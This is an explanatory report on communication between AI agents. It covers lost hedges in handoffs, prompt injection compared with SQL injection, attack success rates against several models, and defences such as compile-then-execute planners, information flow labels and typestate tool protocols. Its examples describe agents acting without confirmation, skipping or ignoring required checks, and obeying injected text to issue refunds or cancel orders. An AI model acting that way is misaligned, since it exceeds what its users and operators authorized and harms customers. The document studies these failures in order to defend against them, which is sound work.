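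Wang and colleagues also measured what survives when one agent summarizes for another. Their score is 1 if every item survives word for word and 0 if every item disappears. With a 25-word limit, the facts needed for the task scored 0.997 for GPT-5-mini and 0.972 for DeepSeek, but hedges such as "probably" and "not confirmed" scored only 0.482 and 0.375. Without the tight limit, hedges scored 0.943 and 0.836.

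This loss of stated uncertainty is especially harmful when an order is ambiguous. An agent that writes "probably cases, not confirmed" has handled the ambiguity well, but if the next agent shortens this to "cases", the warehouse receives a guess that looks like an instruction. More handoffs can increase the loss. In a test with three handoffs where agents recalled only part of the earlier record, the combined score for hedges, warnings and similar limits fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the last. When agents received the whole record, the decline was small and could have been due to chance.

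Numerical confidence can also become misleading. Xia, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) that a confidence signal may change its scope or use when it moves from one component to another. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the item in an order, 90% sure of the unit and 90% sure of the date. If the next program stores "confidence: 0.9" for the whole order, it overstates the true figure, which is about 73% if the three are independent.

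In an example from Xia and colleagues, an employee asks an assistant whether company policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The search finds rules for employees but very little about contractors. If the search tool records this gap, the software can search again or refer the question to a person. If the tool passes on only the passages it found, the next component has no sign that anything is missing.

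A schema that lets a model mark a value as unclear can go further and record the possible readings. Instead of a single date, the field might hold the customer's words and both dates:

```json
{
  "ship_by": {
    "source": "3/4",
    "candidates": ["2027-04-03", "2027-03-04"]
  }
}
```

Ordinary code can then block shipping while the list has more than one entry, which it couldn't reliably do by reading "probably 3 April" in a sentence.

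Requirements can also lose their force while remaining in the text. In the main example in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff still mentions the approval, but as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document.

Sun and colleagues tested this in 1,296 runs with six models, after confirming in each case that the reviewer had found the problem. When the handoff repeated the requirement directly, no agent took a forbidden action. When a series of summaries compressed the requirement, 97.2% of the handoffs weakened or lost it, and 31.9% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that deferred responsibility for the problem weakened or lost the requirement less often (76.7%), but more of those runs ended in a forbidden action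 (60.8%). The acting agent was instructed not to treat a caveat as a reason to stop, so the same handoffs might do less damage in a more cautious system.

An agent can take the correct final action even when the handoff it received was damaged. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, which led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. Telling the acting agent to check for authorization cut this to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as bad as before. The system would have passed a test of its final actions, yet another agent reading the same handoffs without that instruction could still go wrong. Forbidden actions fell to zero when the handoffs explicitly stated that the action must stop, what was missing, who could provide it, and what to do in the meantime.

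### Typed and free-text handoffs compared

Direct evidence is mixed on whether typed handoffs are better than free text in general, as the benefit of explicit fields would suggest. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 48 invented business tasks. Each task had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. One agent read the request and wrote a handoff, two others proposed values, and a fourth made the decision.

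The handoff was either free text or JSON with a list of requirements. In another version, a language model checked the decision against the JSON and could block it. In the strictest version, the first agent had to copy each requirement word for word and restate it as a formal rule. Ordinary code discarded any quotation that wasn't in the request, tested the decision against the rules, and blocked it if one correction didn't fix the problem. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model:

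| Handoff | Broke a requirement | Met both | No decision | Broke one, with a summary in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% | 56.2% |
| JSON, checked by a model | 18.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| Rules, checked by code | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% | 14.6% |

JSON alone beat free text by only three tasks out of 48. The gap grew to nine tasks when another model summarized the handoff, perhaps because separate entries in a list are harder to merge or drop than sentences. The checks made a much bigger difference, but they mostly prevented bad decisions rather than increasing the number of good ones.

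The remaining violations came from the first step, in which the model wrote the rules. It captured about 85% of the requirements, and the code then enforced that incomplete list. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct rules themselves, no decision broke a requirement. Two larger models did well with JSON alone, breaking requirements in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs, compared with 11.1% and 16.7% when they received a cryptographically signed version of the checked rules. Chen and colleagues tested free text only on Qwen3-8B, so the results don't show how the larger models would have done with it.

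Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a typed format. With DeepSeek, limits on the use of a fact survived slightly better in a schema than in free text, but with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 they survived slightly worse. A schema with a correct list of permitted readers for each fact stopped every leak from GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. When the researchers reversed the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, as often as with no warning.

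### Asking a question before passing work on

AgentAsk, a system by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), asks for clarification when a message between agents is unclear. At each handoff, a small model decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say.

Its design came from a study of 824 logs of multi-agent systems, in which annotators sorted handoff mistakes into four types. Three closely match the problems in the order. Data gaps, where information is missing, made up 29.1% of the mistakes. Referential drift, where two agents use the same word for different things, as with "the blue ones", made up 27.3%. Signal corruption, where later agents accept a plain error as true, made up 36.8%. The remaining 6.8% were capability gaps, where an agent received work it wasn't suited to.

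Earlier work had already pointed to handoffs as a source of failure. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, known for its MAST taxonomy of failures, which found that a team of agents doesn't reliably beat one strong agent and that success on hard programming tasks could fall to about 25%. Chen and colleagues describe a later study by Li and Wang in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when a coordinating agent delegated the work. Chen and colleagues also mention MasDrift, a system that reduced unauthorized actions by reminding agents of the original request at every call.

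Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk's model first on questions from a stronger model and then by trial and error. AgentAsk's model earned a reward if one question was enough, and lost points if another was needed or if it asked too often. They added it to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points, but on school maths problems GPT-5 added 29% to the response time and 34% to the cost, compared with 8% and 4.9% for AgentAsk.

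Asking questions worked best when information was missing. One question settled 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted values, but only 58.3% of cases where agents meant different things by the same word. These figures overstate success, because a case counted as settled if no further question seemed necessary, even if the answer was wrong. The agents doing the work also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which has more to gain from help than a current model.

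In the order example, the customer should be asked whether "a dozen" means bottles or cases, because only the customer knows. If the warehouse's model queries the order system's model instead, it may get back the same guess, stated more confidently. The question should also spell out the readings ("12 single bottles or 12 cases?"), because a customer with a different reading in mind could easily answer yes to "Is this order correct?"

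Asking about everything would annoy customers and delay orders. As with best-effort output, the system can compare costs, in this case the cost of guessing and the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong shipment costs €50 and a question costs €2 in staff time and delay. If there is a 10% chance that the unit is wrong, guessing costs €5 on average, so the system should ask. If the customer's past orders reduce that chance to 1%, guessing costs €0.50 on average, so the warehouse should ship without asking.

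### Whether agents should use natural language at all

Some researchers think the medium itself is at fault. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that natural language is structurally unsuited to communication between agents. A model represents a situation internally as long lists of numbers, and to send a message it has to turn these into words:

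*f*: *H* → *L*

Here *H* is the space of internal states and *L* the space of possible texts. Many different states lead to the same text, so the receiver can't recover the sender's exact state. Each exchange adds another discrepancy, and over many rounds the agents drift apart. The paper adds that training a model to predict the next word doesn't teach it to keep to a role or track what other agents are doing.

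Zhou and colleagues contrast today's systems with older agent languages such as KQML, which defined the preconditions and expected effects of each type of message. They would like future models to learn structured communication from the start, though they grant that ordinary language makes a system easier for people to read, supervise and correct.

The mathematical part of this argument would also count against typed records. A typed record maps many internal states to one message too, and the five fields of the order record discard far more than a paragraph would. Nobody considers this a defect, because the warehouse needs only the details of what to ship, not everything the order system has computed. Losing information does harm only if the missing part would have changed what the receiver does. If agents exchanged their internal numbers instead, the warehouse's validator couldn't check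 the order and its staff couldn't read it.

The best reason to keep natural language between agents is that it can convey information the schema has no field for. An item code or a deadline is better sent in a field with one fixed meaning, but an order may also come with the remark that the loading bay is closed until Thursday and the driver should use the side entrance. If the schema's designers didn't anticipate such a remark, a purely typed interface would drop it or force it into a field meant for something else. A sentence can convey it without any change to either system.

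Many systems can combine typed fields with ordinary language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a message format in which the sender picks one of eight purposes, such as "inform", "request" or "failure", then writes the content in ordinary language and can attach structured data. The label shows whether "twelve cases by 3 April" is an order or a report of one. The words themselves can still be ambiguous, so the warehouse would still need the item, quantity, unit and date in typed fields, with only the remark about the side entrance as text.

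The two firms then have to agree on what happens when the text and the fields conflict. If the quantity field contains 12 and the note reads "make it 20 if you can", a conventional program will ship 12 and ignore the note, while a model may ship 20. Unless the contract specifies which one takes precedence, the order is ambiguous again.

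## Data and instructions: why a text field can become a command

A conventional order program does not interpret a note such as "make it 20 if you can". It copies the text into a field called "note", and somebody at the warehouse reads it later on the packing slip. Even if the note contained the exact name of one of the warehouse's functions, the program would store it in the same way. The program calls ship_goods because a programmer wrote that call, and the customer supplies only some of the values.

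A language model that handles the order receives its developer's instructions, the order record and the note as one sequence of tokens. Any part of the sequence can affect the next token, so the note can influence which commands the model issues through tool calls. The firm often wants this, because a remark about the side entrance is useful only if it can change what happens. But a customer can also use the note to request something they have no right to, such as shipment before payment.

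An equation makes the lost separation exact. Let *s* be the developer's instructions, *a* a command, and *v* and *w* any two notes. The note is purely data if

Pr(*a* | *s*, *v*) = Pr(*a* | *s*, *w*)

for every command, so that changing the note never changes the chance that the system issues it. A conventional program satisfies this unless a programmer has deliberately written code that reads the note. A model that reads the note before it chooses a command offers no such guarantee.

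### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, happens when outside text that a model reads during a task makes it do something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to a design error in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

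Outside text needn't be malicious to be mistaken for a command. A customer might forward a colleague's email that includes the words "cancel everything we have on order", and the warehouse's agent might cancel it all. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, compares the problem to dictating the manual for a dictation program. The manual has to contain phrases such as "delete last word", and the program has to type them instead of executing them.

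Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs query most databases in a language called SQL, and web developers used to build each query by joining their own SQL to whatever a visitor had typed. If a customer's name was O'Brien, the apostrophe ended the quoted text early and the database treated "Brien" as SQL. Usually this only caused an error, but an attacker who chose the text carefully could read or change the whole database.

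Parameterised queries solved the problem by splitting the work into two steps. The program first sends a statement with gaps in it:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET note = ? WHERE order_id = ?
```

The database parses this statement and fixes its structure before it receives the note and the order ID. It then puts these values into the gaps without parsing them as SQL, so the statement does the same thing whatever the note contains. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, though developers adopted better habits only after a decade of break-ins.

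No equivalent is known inside a language model, because a model predicts each token from all the previous ones, with no separate parsing step in which to fix the structure. Developers can mark the note as data, train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions, or scan the note for suspicious wording. The first two make the model less likely to obey the note but don't rule it out. Scanning for known phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and advises against using a model at all where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

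The weakness is also hard to remove without making models less useful. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks (2025)* argues that models blur the line between code and data by design, and that their flexible reasoning depends on this. If a note could never affect a model's actions, the model couldn't act on the remark about the side entrance.

### Recognising input before acting on it

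Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a branch of computer security that traces many break-ins to inputs that are too complicated to check. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the argument. A program's input language is the set of messages it should accept. A grammar is the set of rules that defines this language, and a recogniser is code that accepts every message in it, rejects all others, and always finishes. LangSec's main rule, as Brady and Smith put it in the LangSec workshop abstracts (2026), is to "fully recognize untrusted input before processing it".

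The rule is practical only for simple languages. A finite automaton is enough for an item code, but JSON's nested brackets also require a stack to track which brackets are still open. Languages that an automaton with a stack can recognise without guessing are called deterministic context-free. A program can decide whether two grammars for such languages accept exactly the same messages. For context-free languages in general, this question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

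Two firms that share a format usually write separate software to read it. If the order system and the warehouse system end a text field at different places, an attacker can write a message that passes as harmless in one and triggers an action in the other. Sassaman and colleagues cite such attacks on X.509, the format of the certificates that identify websites. They explain SQL injection similarly. The attacker's query is valid SQL, but outside the much smaller set of queries the application was supposed to send.

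Natural language fails the LangSec test badly, since no grammar accepts the emails that are safe to act on and rejects the rest. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) goes further and argues that a program would have to solve undecidable problems to determine whether an arbitrary message will cause harm. This is convincing for agents that can run any code they write, but too strong for a model with a limit on the length of its reply. Such a model always stops, so somebody could test an email by running the model on it in isolation. But the test would be as complicated as the system it was meant to protect, and the result would hold only for that exact prompt.

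O'Connor's alternative is a small language for messages between agents, with eight basic message types. Agents can teach each other new types while they are running, but a new type may not refer to itself, exceed fixed limits on size and time, or redefine any of the original eight. O'Connor gives a computer-checked proof that the language stays deterministic context-free however many types the agents add. The tradeoff is that a new type can't add up the lines of an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier message, so application code has to do both.

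O'Connor's messages can still contain quoted English, such as "The meeting is at 3pm" in one example message to another agent. The parser can identify exactly where the quotation begins and ends, just as a JSON parser can with the order's note. If a model then reads the quotation, the text joins the model's other tokens and the boundary is lost. O'Connor's guarantee covers only the software that parses and expands messages, not what agents do with them afterwards.

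Grammars are more useful when applied to the model's output. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) describes tools that run whatever SQL a model writes. Once an injected note reaches the model, it can reach the whole database through such a tool. A tool that accepts only an order ID and one of four kinds of enquiry has a far smaller input language. Ordinary code can recognise every valid call, and the worst an injected note can do is make the model choose the wrong enquiry or the wrong order.

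### How often current models follow injected text

Developers have made models much harder to mislead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attack on Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of working with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Other safety filters diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, which resisted the attacks about equally well.

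Those attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give false confidence. In a second test, Gray Swan used an attacking program that it had trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios. The program made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran the models both with and without filters that look for injected instructions:

| Model, with thinking on | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios broken, with filters |
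|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The test is harsher than most real attacks, because an outsider seldom knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts at it unnoticed. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 with filters had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 45%. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, and a firm can't tell from the average whether its own task is one of them.

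Results also depend heavily on the attacker. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. The later coding results are probably due more to better attacks than to worse models. A low success rate is reassuring for a system that only summarises customers' emails. If the system can also issue refunds, an attacker can keep sending emails until one works, whereas a parameterised query doesn't become less safe with repeated attempts.

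### Fixing the plan before the model reads the note

Software outside the model can restore the separation by having the model choose the commands before any untrusted text arrives. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works in this way. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, explain that a model first turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter then runs it. Untrusted text can only become the value of a variable. For the warehouse, the program might look like this:

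```
order = read_fields(email, [item, quantity, unit, date])
if order is complete:
    reserve(order)
    ship(order, address_on_file)
else:
    ask_customer(order.missing)
```

An email can't trigger a refund here, however persuasive it is, because the program contains no instruction to issue one. The program's structure is fixed before the email arrives, as it is in the SQL statement with gaps.

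CaMeL was built for agents whose tools have documentation. Websites are harder because many actions appear only after earlier clicks, so a planner without access to the site can't determine which actions are possible. Chow and colleagues therefore wrote a typed interface to each site by hand for Baya, their web agent from November 2026. Each operation has declared types, preconditions, postconditions and errors, which is most of what a formal contract contains. A model writes a Python program against this interface and tests it with simulated replies, without access to the site. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

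If the program fails, the planning model can revise it up to three times, but it sees only a restricted error message. The message can indicate that the quantity is missing, but it cannot include product reviews or any other content from the site's users, because a malicious review quoted there would reach the model.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with agents that choose each action after looking at the latest page. They used 581 ordinary tasks on four sites, and tested security separately with 84 attack cases on two of them. The results are averages over three models in each test:

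| | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Step-by-step agent with APIs and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s | $0.16 |

The attack figures for the step-by-step agents overstate the damage, because they include any action that served the attacker's aim. Attackers fully achieved their goal in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, where they succeeded in 5.6% of cases. Baya's result of zero is still more reassuring than the same result would be for an ordinary model, because it follows from Baya's design and doesn't depend only on which attacks Chow and colleagues tried.

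Much of Baya's lead in completed tasks comes from a discussion forum, where the step-by-step agents always completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the other three sites together, the step-by-step agent with APIs matched Baya when both used Gemini 3.5 Flash (77%) and beat it by 76% to 71% with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Baya stayed well ahead with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the shopping site, a person can repeat an order with one click on "Reorder", while a program has to find the old order, create a basket, fill it, and supply the address and payment details. Security therefore didn't reduce success much on these tasks, but it roughly doubled the cost and almost quadrupled the time compared with the step-by-step agent that had the same APIs.

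Baya can't handle a request whose steps depend on what the untrusted text contains, such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says". An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such tasks in the benchmark, but a customer may write "same as last time, but send the jars to our other branch, and cancel the rest if that's a problem". Unless the program already has a branch for this, a person has to handle the request.

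Baya also requires some of the interface work that developers hoped to avoid by using language models. The forum's own API had 16 operations, enough for only 33% of its tasks, so Chow and colleagues had to write the rest. The interface also has to be updated whenever the site changes. Chow and colleagues suggest that an agent could one day build these interfaces itself, but text injected into the site might then influence the trusted operations that the planner later uses.

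### Restricting what untrusted values can affect

A fixed plan determines which operations can run, but untrusted text can still supply their arguments. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, apply information flow control, a method that tracks where each piece of data came from and limits where it may go. In their system, a monitor keeps untrusted input out of the planning step. The same method can protect arguments. Software labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and a value computed from several others gets the lowest label among them:

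label(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = min(label(*x*), label(*y*))

The warehouse could let ship_goods accept an untrusted quantity, such as one from the email, but require a trusted address. If a note supplied a new delivery address, the call would fail even if the model had copied the address into the right field.

The drawback is that the untrusted label spreads. If a model summarises the email together with the customer's account record, the whole summary becomes untrusted, even if most of it came from the record. A customer who really has moved must also change the address some other way, such as by logging in. David C mentions a cruder rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a customer's email could then do only what the customer could do alone, so it could place an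 order but not approve a discount.

Typed return values limit how much information untrusted text can pass on. A second model, with no tools, reads the text and returns only a value of a fixed type. A choice among three units conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, and a whole number from 1 to 1,000 about 10 bits, which is too little to hold an instruction. The protection disappears if the type is "text" and another model reads the result, because even a 200-character field can hold an instruction.

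Untrusted Content Masking, which Chow and colleagues tested beside Baya, uses this method. It hides the parts of a page written by outsiders, and the main agent can learn about them only through a second model with typed replies. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, no attack influenced either system in 48 cases, but masking completed 75.3% of the ordinary tasks and Baya completed 92.9%. Masking also needs hand-written rules for what to hide on each site.

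The remark about the side entrance doesn't fit into a number or a list of units. The warehouse can still print it on the packing slip for the driver, as a conventional system would. The warehouse loses only the convenience of having the agent rearrange the delivery by itself.

### When the text is false

These defences don't check whether the untrusted text is true. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem, giving the example of a seller whose text persuades an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the real product. The agent was supposed to buy something, so none of its operations is unexpected. Typed values don't help, because a false value can still be valid under its schema.

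False text can also change which branch of a fixed plan runs, even though the programmer wrote every branch. Suppose the plan is to ship goods before payment if the customer has a credit agreement, and a model checks for an agreement by reading the customer's email. A customer without one can then get the goods before paying by claiming to have one.

People can also type false information into web forms, but the designer of a form decides which facts to take from the customer, and would look up a credit agreement in the firm's own database. A model may take that fact from wherever it appears. The plan should therefore use the firm's records for anything a customer could gain by misstating, and take the item and quantity from the customer.

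A web agent often has no such records to consult. Chow and colleagues class as safe the task of adding the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a basket, because a fixed program can sort the products without a model. If a seller has posted fake reviews, the program will correctly sort the products by the resulting ratings but put the wrong headphones in the basket.

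## Runtime checking: enforcing the order and conditions of actions

An agent that shops for headphones can fix its whole plan before it reads any reviews, but an agent that talks to customers has to choose its actions during the conversation, because each step depends on what the customer writes back. The model can therefore choose the right action at the wrong time. Suppose somebody asks for €40 back on a broken case of bottles, and the model sends the refund system a record with a real order ID, the correct amount and a permitted reason. The record passes validation, but the refund is still wrong if nobody has confirmed that the person asking placed the order.

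A schema can't express the rule that an identity check must come before a refund, because the rule concerns what happened before the message arrived. A conventional program follows the rule because a programmer wrote the code to always run the check first. In most agent systems, the rule is a sentence in the prompt, and the model has access to every tool from the start, so it can call the refund tool before checking identity.

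Models sometimes break such rules even when they have all the relevant facts. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long written policies, describes agents that carried out a required check and then acted against its result. One looked up who had approved an action and concluded it was the finance controller, although the user ID it retrieved belonged to a junior analyst. Others skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed. The paper recommends enforcing such rules in ordinary code outside the model.

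### Protocols, typestate and session types

A finite-state protocol is a precise way to write down a state machine such as the one for an order. It has five parts:

*P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*)

*S* is a finite set of states, *A* a set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state and *F* the set of final states. The function *δ*(*s*, *a*) gives the state or states that action *a* can lead to from state *s*. If *δ*(*s*, *a*) has no value, the action is illegal in that state, so checking a call takes one table lookup.

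Programming languages have enforced rules of this kind for decades. Typestate, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced in 1986, makes the operations allowed on an object depend on its state. For example, an ordinary type allows a program to read from a file, but typestate allows this only while the file is open, so a compiler can reject any program that might read a closed file. Session types, which go back to Kohei Honda's work in 1993, similarly specify the order of messages between programs. The warehouse's side of an exchange might have the type "receive an order, send yes or no, end", and the order system's side would have the type "send an order, receive yes or no, end". If each program conforms to its type, neither receives a message it isn't ready for.

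Both methods normally inspect a program before it runs. A language model has no program text to inspect, since its next call depends on its weights and the whole conversation so far. Software therefore has to check each call as the model makes it. By 2013, researchers had described monitors that check untrusted programs against session types at run time.

### A refund agent, state by state

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, applies typestate to agents. Concordat is a Python library in which a developer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state to which it leads. The library builds a protocol from these marks, and rejects the protocol if any state has no route to a final one. Sikaroudi's example is an agent that handles refunds:

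| State | Tool on offer | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | verified, or denied if the check fails |
| verified | propose_refund | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | approve_refund (request only) | refunded or denied, as the approver decides |
| refunded or denied | none | none: the session is over |

At the start, the model's list of tools contains only verify_identity, so the model cannot call a refund tool however urgently the customer asks for the money. If the identity check succeeds, propose_refund replaces verify_identity in the list.

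A model can still try to call a tool that isn't on its list, but Concordat rejects the call before any of the tool's code runs, returns an error to the model and leaves the state unchanged. It also turns off parallel tool calls, because a model that sent two calls at once would generate the second without information about the state after the first.

Only a person can take the last step, approving the refund. The model can request approve_refund, which produces a question such as "Refund $40?", but the answer comes from outside the model. Concordat passes the question to a function the application supplies, so the firm has to make sure this function asks a person.

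The protocol controls the sequence of steps but not the amounts. By itself, it would let the model propose $4,000 for a $40 case, or propose one amount and request approval for another. Code inside the tools would have to compare the figures. The approver in the example sees only an amount, and would need to see the order too to notice a mistake.

In the first live run, withholding tools led a model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and ended every tool result with a list of the actions legal at that point.

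Concordat also checks later changes by other programmers. If someone extends the refund agent with an instant_refund tool that goes straight to "refunded", the library rejects the new agent as soon as Python reads its definition and prints the route that the original agent requires.

### Fifty airline tasks with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested the library on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The protocol for this test needed only two working states. In "chatting", the agent could look things up but change nothing. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to "confirmed", where the tools that change bookings became available. Any other customer message moved it back.

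The simulated customers had an extra instruction to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they replied with something like "just do it and stop asking", and agreed only if the agent asked again. The standard agent had the same policy in its prompt but could use every tool at any time.

| Model and agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
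|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| gpt-4.1, Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |

In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and refused to confirm. The standard agent created a new booking the customer never asked for. The Concordat agent asked again, got a "yes" and made the right change.

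Haiku didn't break the rule in either version when customers were cooperative. A rule in a prompt can therefore pass every ordinary test and still fail when a customer loses patience. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 also didn't break the rule in a short run, but Sikaroudi didn't test it under pressure.

Enforcement seems to have prevented few tasks from being completed, though the test is too small to rule out a moderate loss. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent, which could be chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the Concordat agent to restate the change and ask again. With these, the gpt-4.1 version transferred seven customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. Sikaroudi never ran the same model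 with and without the sentences, so their effect is unknown.

The benchmark's score missed most of the violations. In the first of the three Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change got full marks because the database ended up as expected. Similarly, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations with a perfect score on a related benchmark contained at least one breach of procedure. Some breaches were minor, such as doing a sum without the required calculator tool. But a firm that checks only the final state of its database won't notice when its agent makes changes without asking for permission.

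The Concordat agent could only score zero violations, because the code that unlocked the tools and the code that counted violations used the same test for "yes". The useful evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little the number of completed tasks changed. To check that the violations were real, Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had either pushed back or confirmed nothing.

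### What counts as a "yes"

In the other two cases, the customer had written "go ahead". Most people would take this as consent, but the policy required a "yes", so the keyword test counted a violation. The same test would accept "yes, but not that one". It would also accept "yes, I have my booking number here", which would let the agent use every tool that changes bookings, even before it had proposed a change.

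The keyword test thus puts an ambiguous interface inside a formal one. The protocol specifies exactly what may happen in the "confirmed" state, but when the session enters that state depends on a sentence in ordinary English. "Yes" is ambiguous in the same way as "a dozen of the blue ones", but here a wrong reading unlocks an action.

The ambiguity remains when a model interprets the sentence. In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent records a customer's approval by calling a tool named action_confirmed. Ordinary code can then require that call before any change. But if the model takes "just do it" as consent, it will make the call, and the code will allow the change.

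Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button. For the warehouse, the button might read "Ship 12 cases of BLU-0417 by 4 March 2027", and clicking it could send back a hash of those details. If the model later changed the quantity, the hash would no longer match and the code would refuse the shipment.

### Rules applied to a chosen action

Concordat limits what the model can choose. Other systems let the model choose freely and inspect its choice before executing it. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, works in this way. A warehouse rule in its notation might look like this:

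```
rule @new_address
trigger ship_goods
check !is_address_on_file
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the model calls ship_goods, the software checks whether the address is on file. If it isn't, the software pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider, although the last option leaves the decision with the model.

AgentSpec guarantees that a rule takes effect whenever its trigger occurs and its check is true. Evaluating the checks took about one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. In tests with a robot agent, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The guarantee depends on the check being right. For example, the pouring rule relies on someone having correctly listed the objects that are allowed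 to get wet.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, starts by blocking everything. Its rules allow or forbid a tool for particular arguments, and the software refuses any call that no rule allows. Because different tasks need different tools, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

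*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent can narrow an agent's permissions without approval, but a user must approve any extension. In tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval. Shi and colleagues built Progent mainly to defend against hostile text, but the same limit also restrains an agent that is simply mistaken. The limit doesn't ensure that the initial rules were right. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that if a user approves a bad extension, the guarantee no longer holds for that call.

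Rules about order need a record of earlier calls. Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that keeps such a record and checks each proposed call against it. A rule that the warehouse must reserve an order *o* before shipping it would read roughly as

ship(*o*) at time *t* ⇒ reserve(*o*) succeeded at some time *t*′ < *t*

The rule uses the same *o* on both sides so that a reservation for one order doesn't permit the shipment of another. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model choose again, and returns an error after too many attempts.

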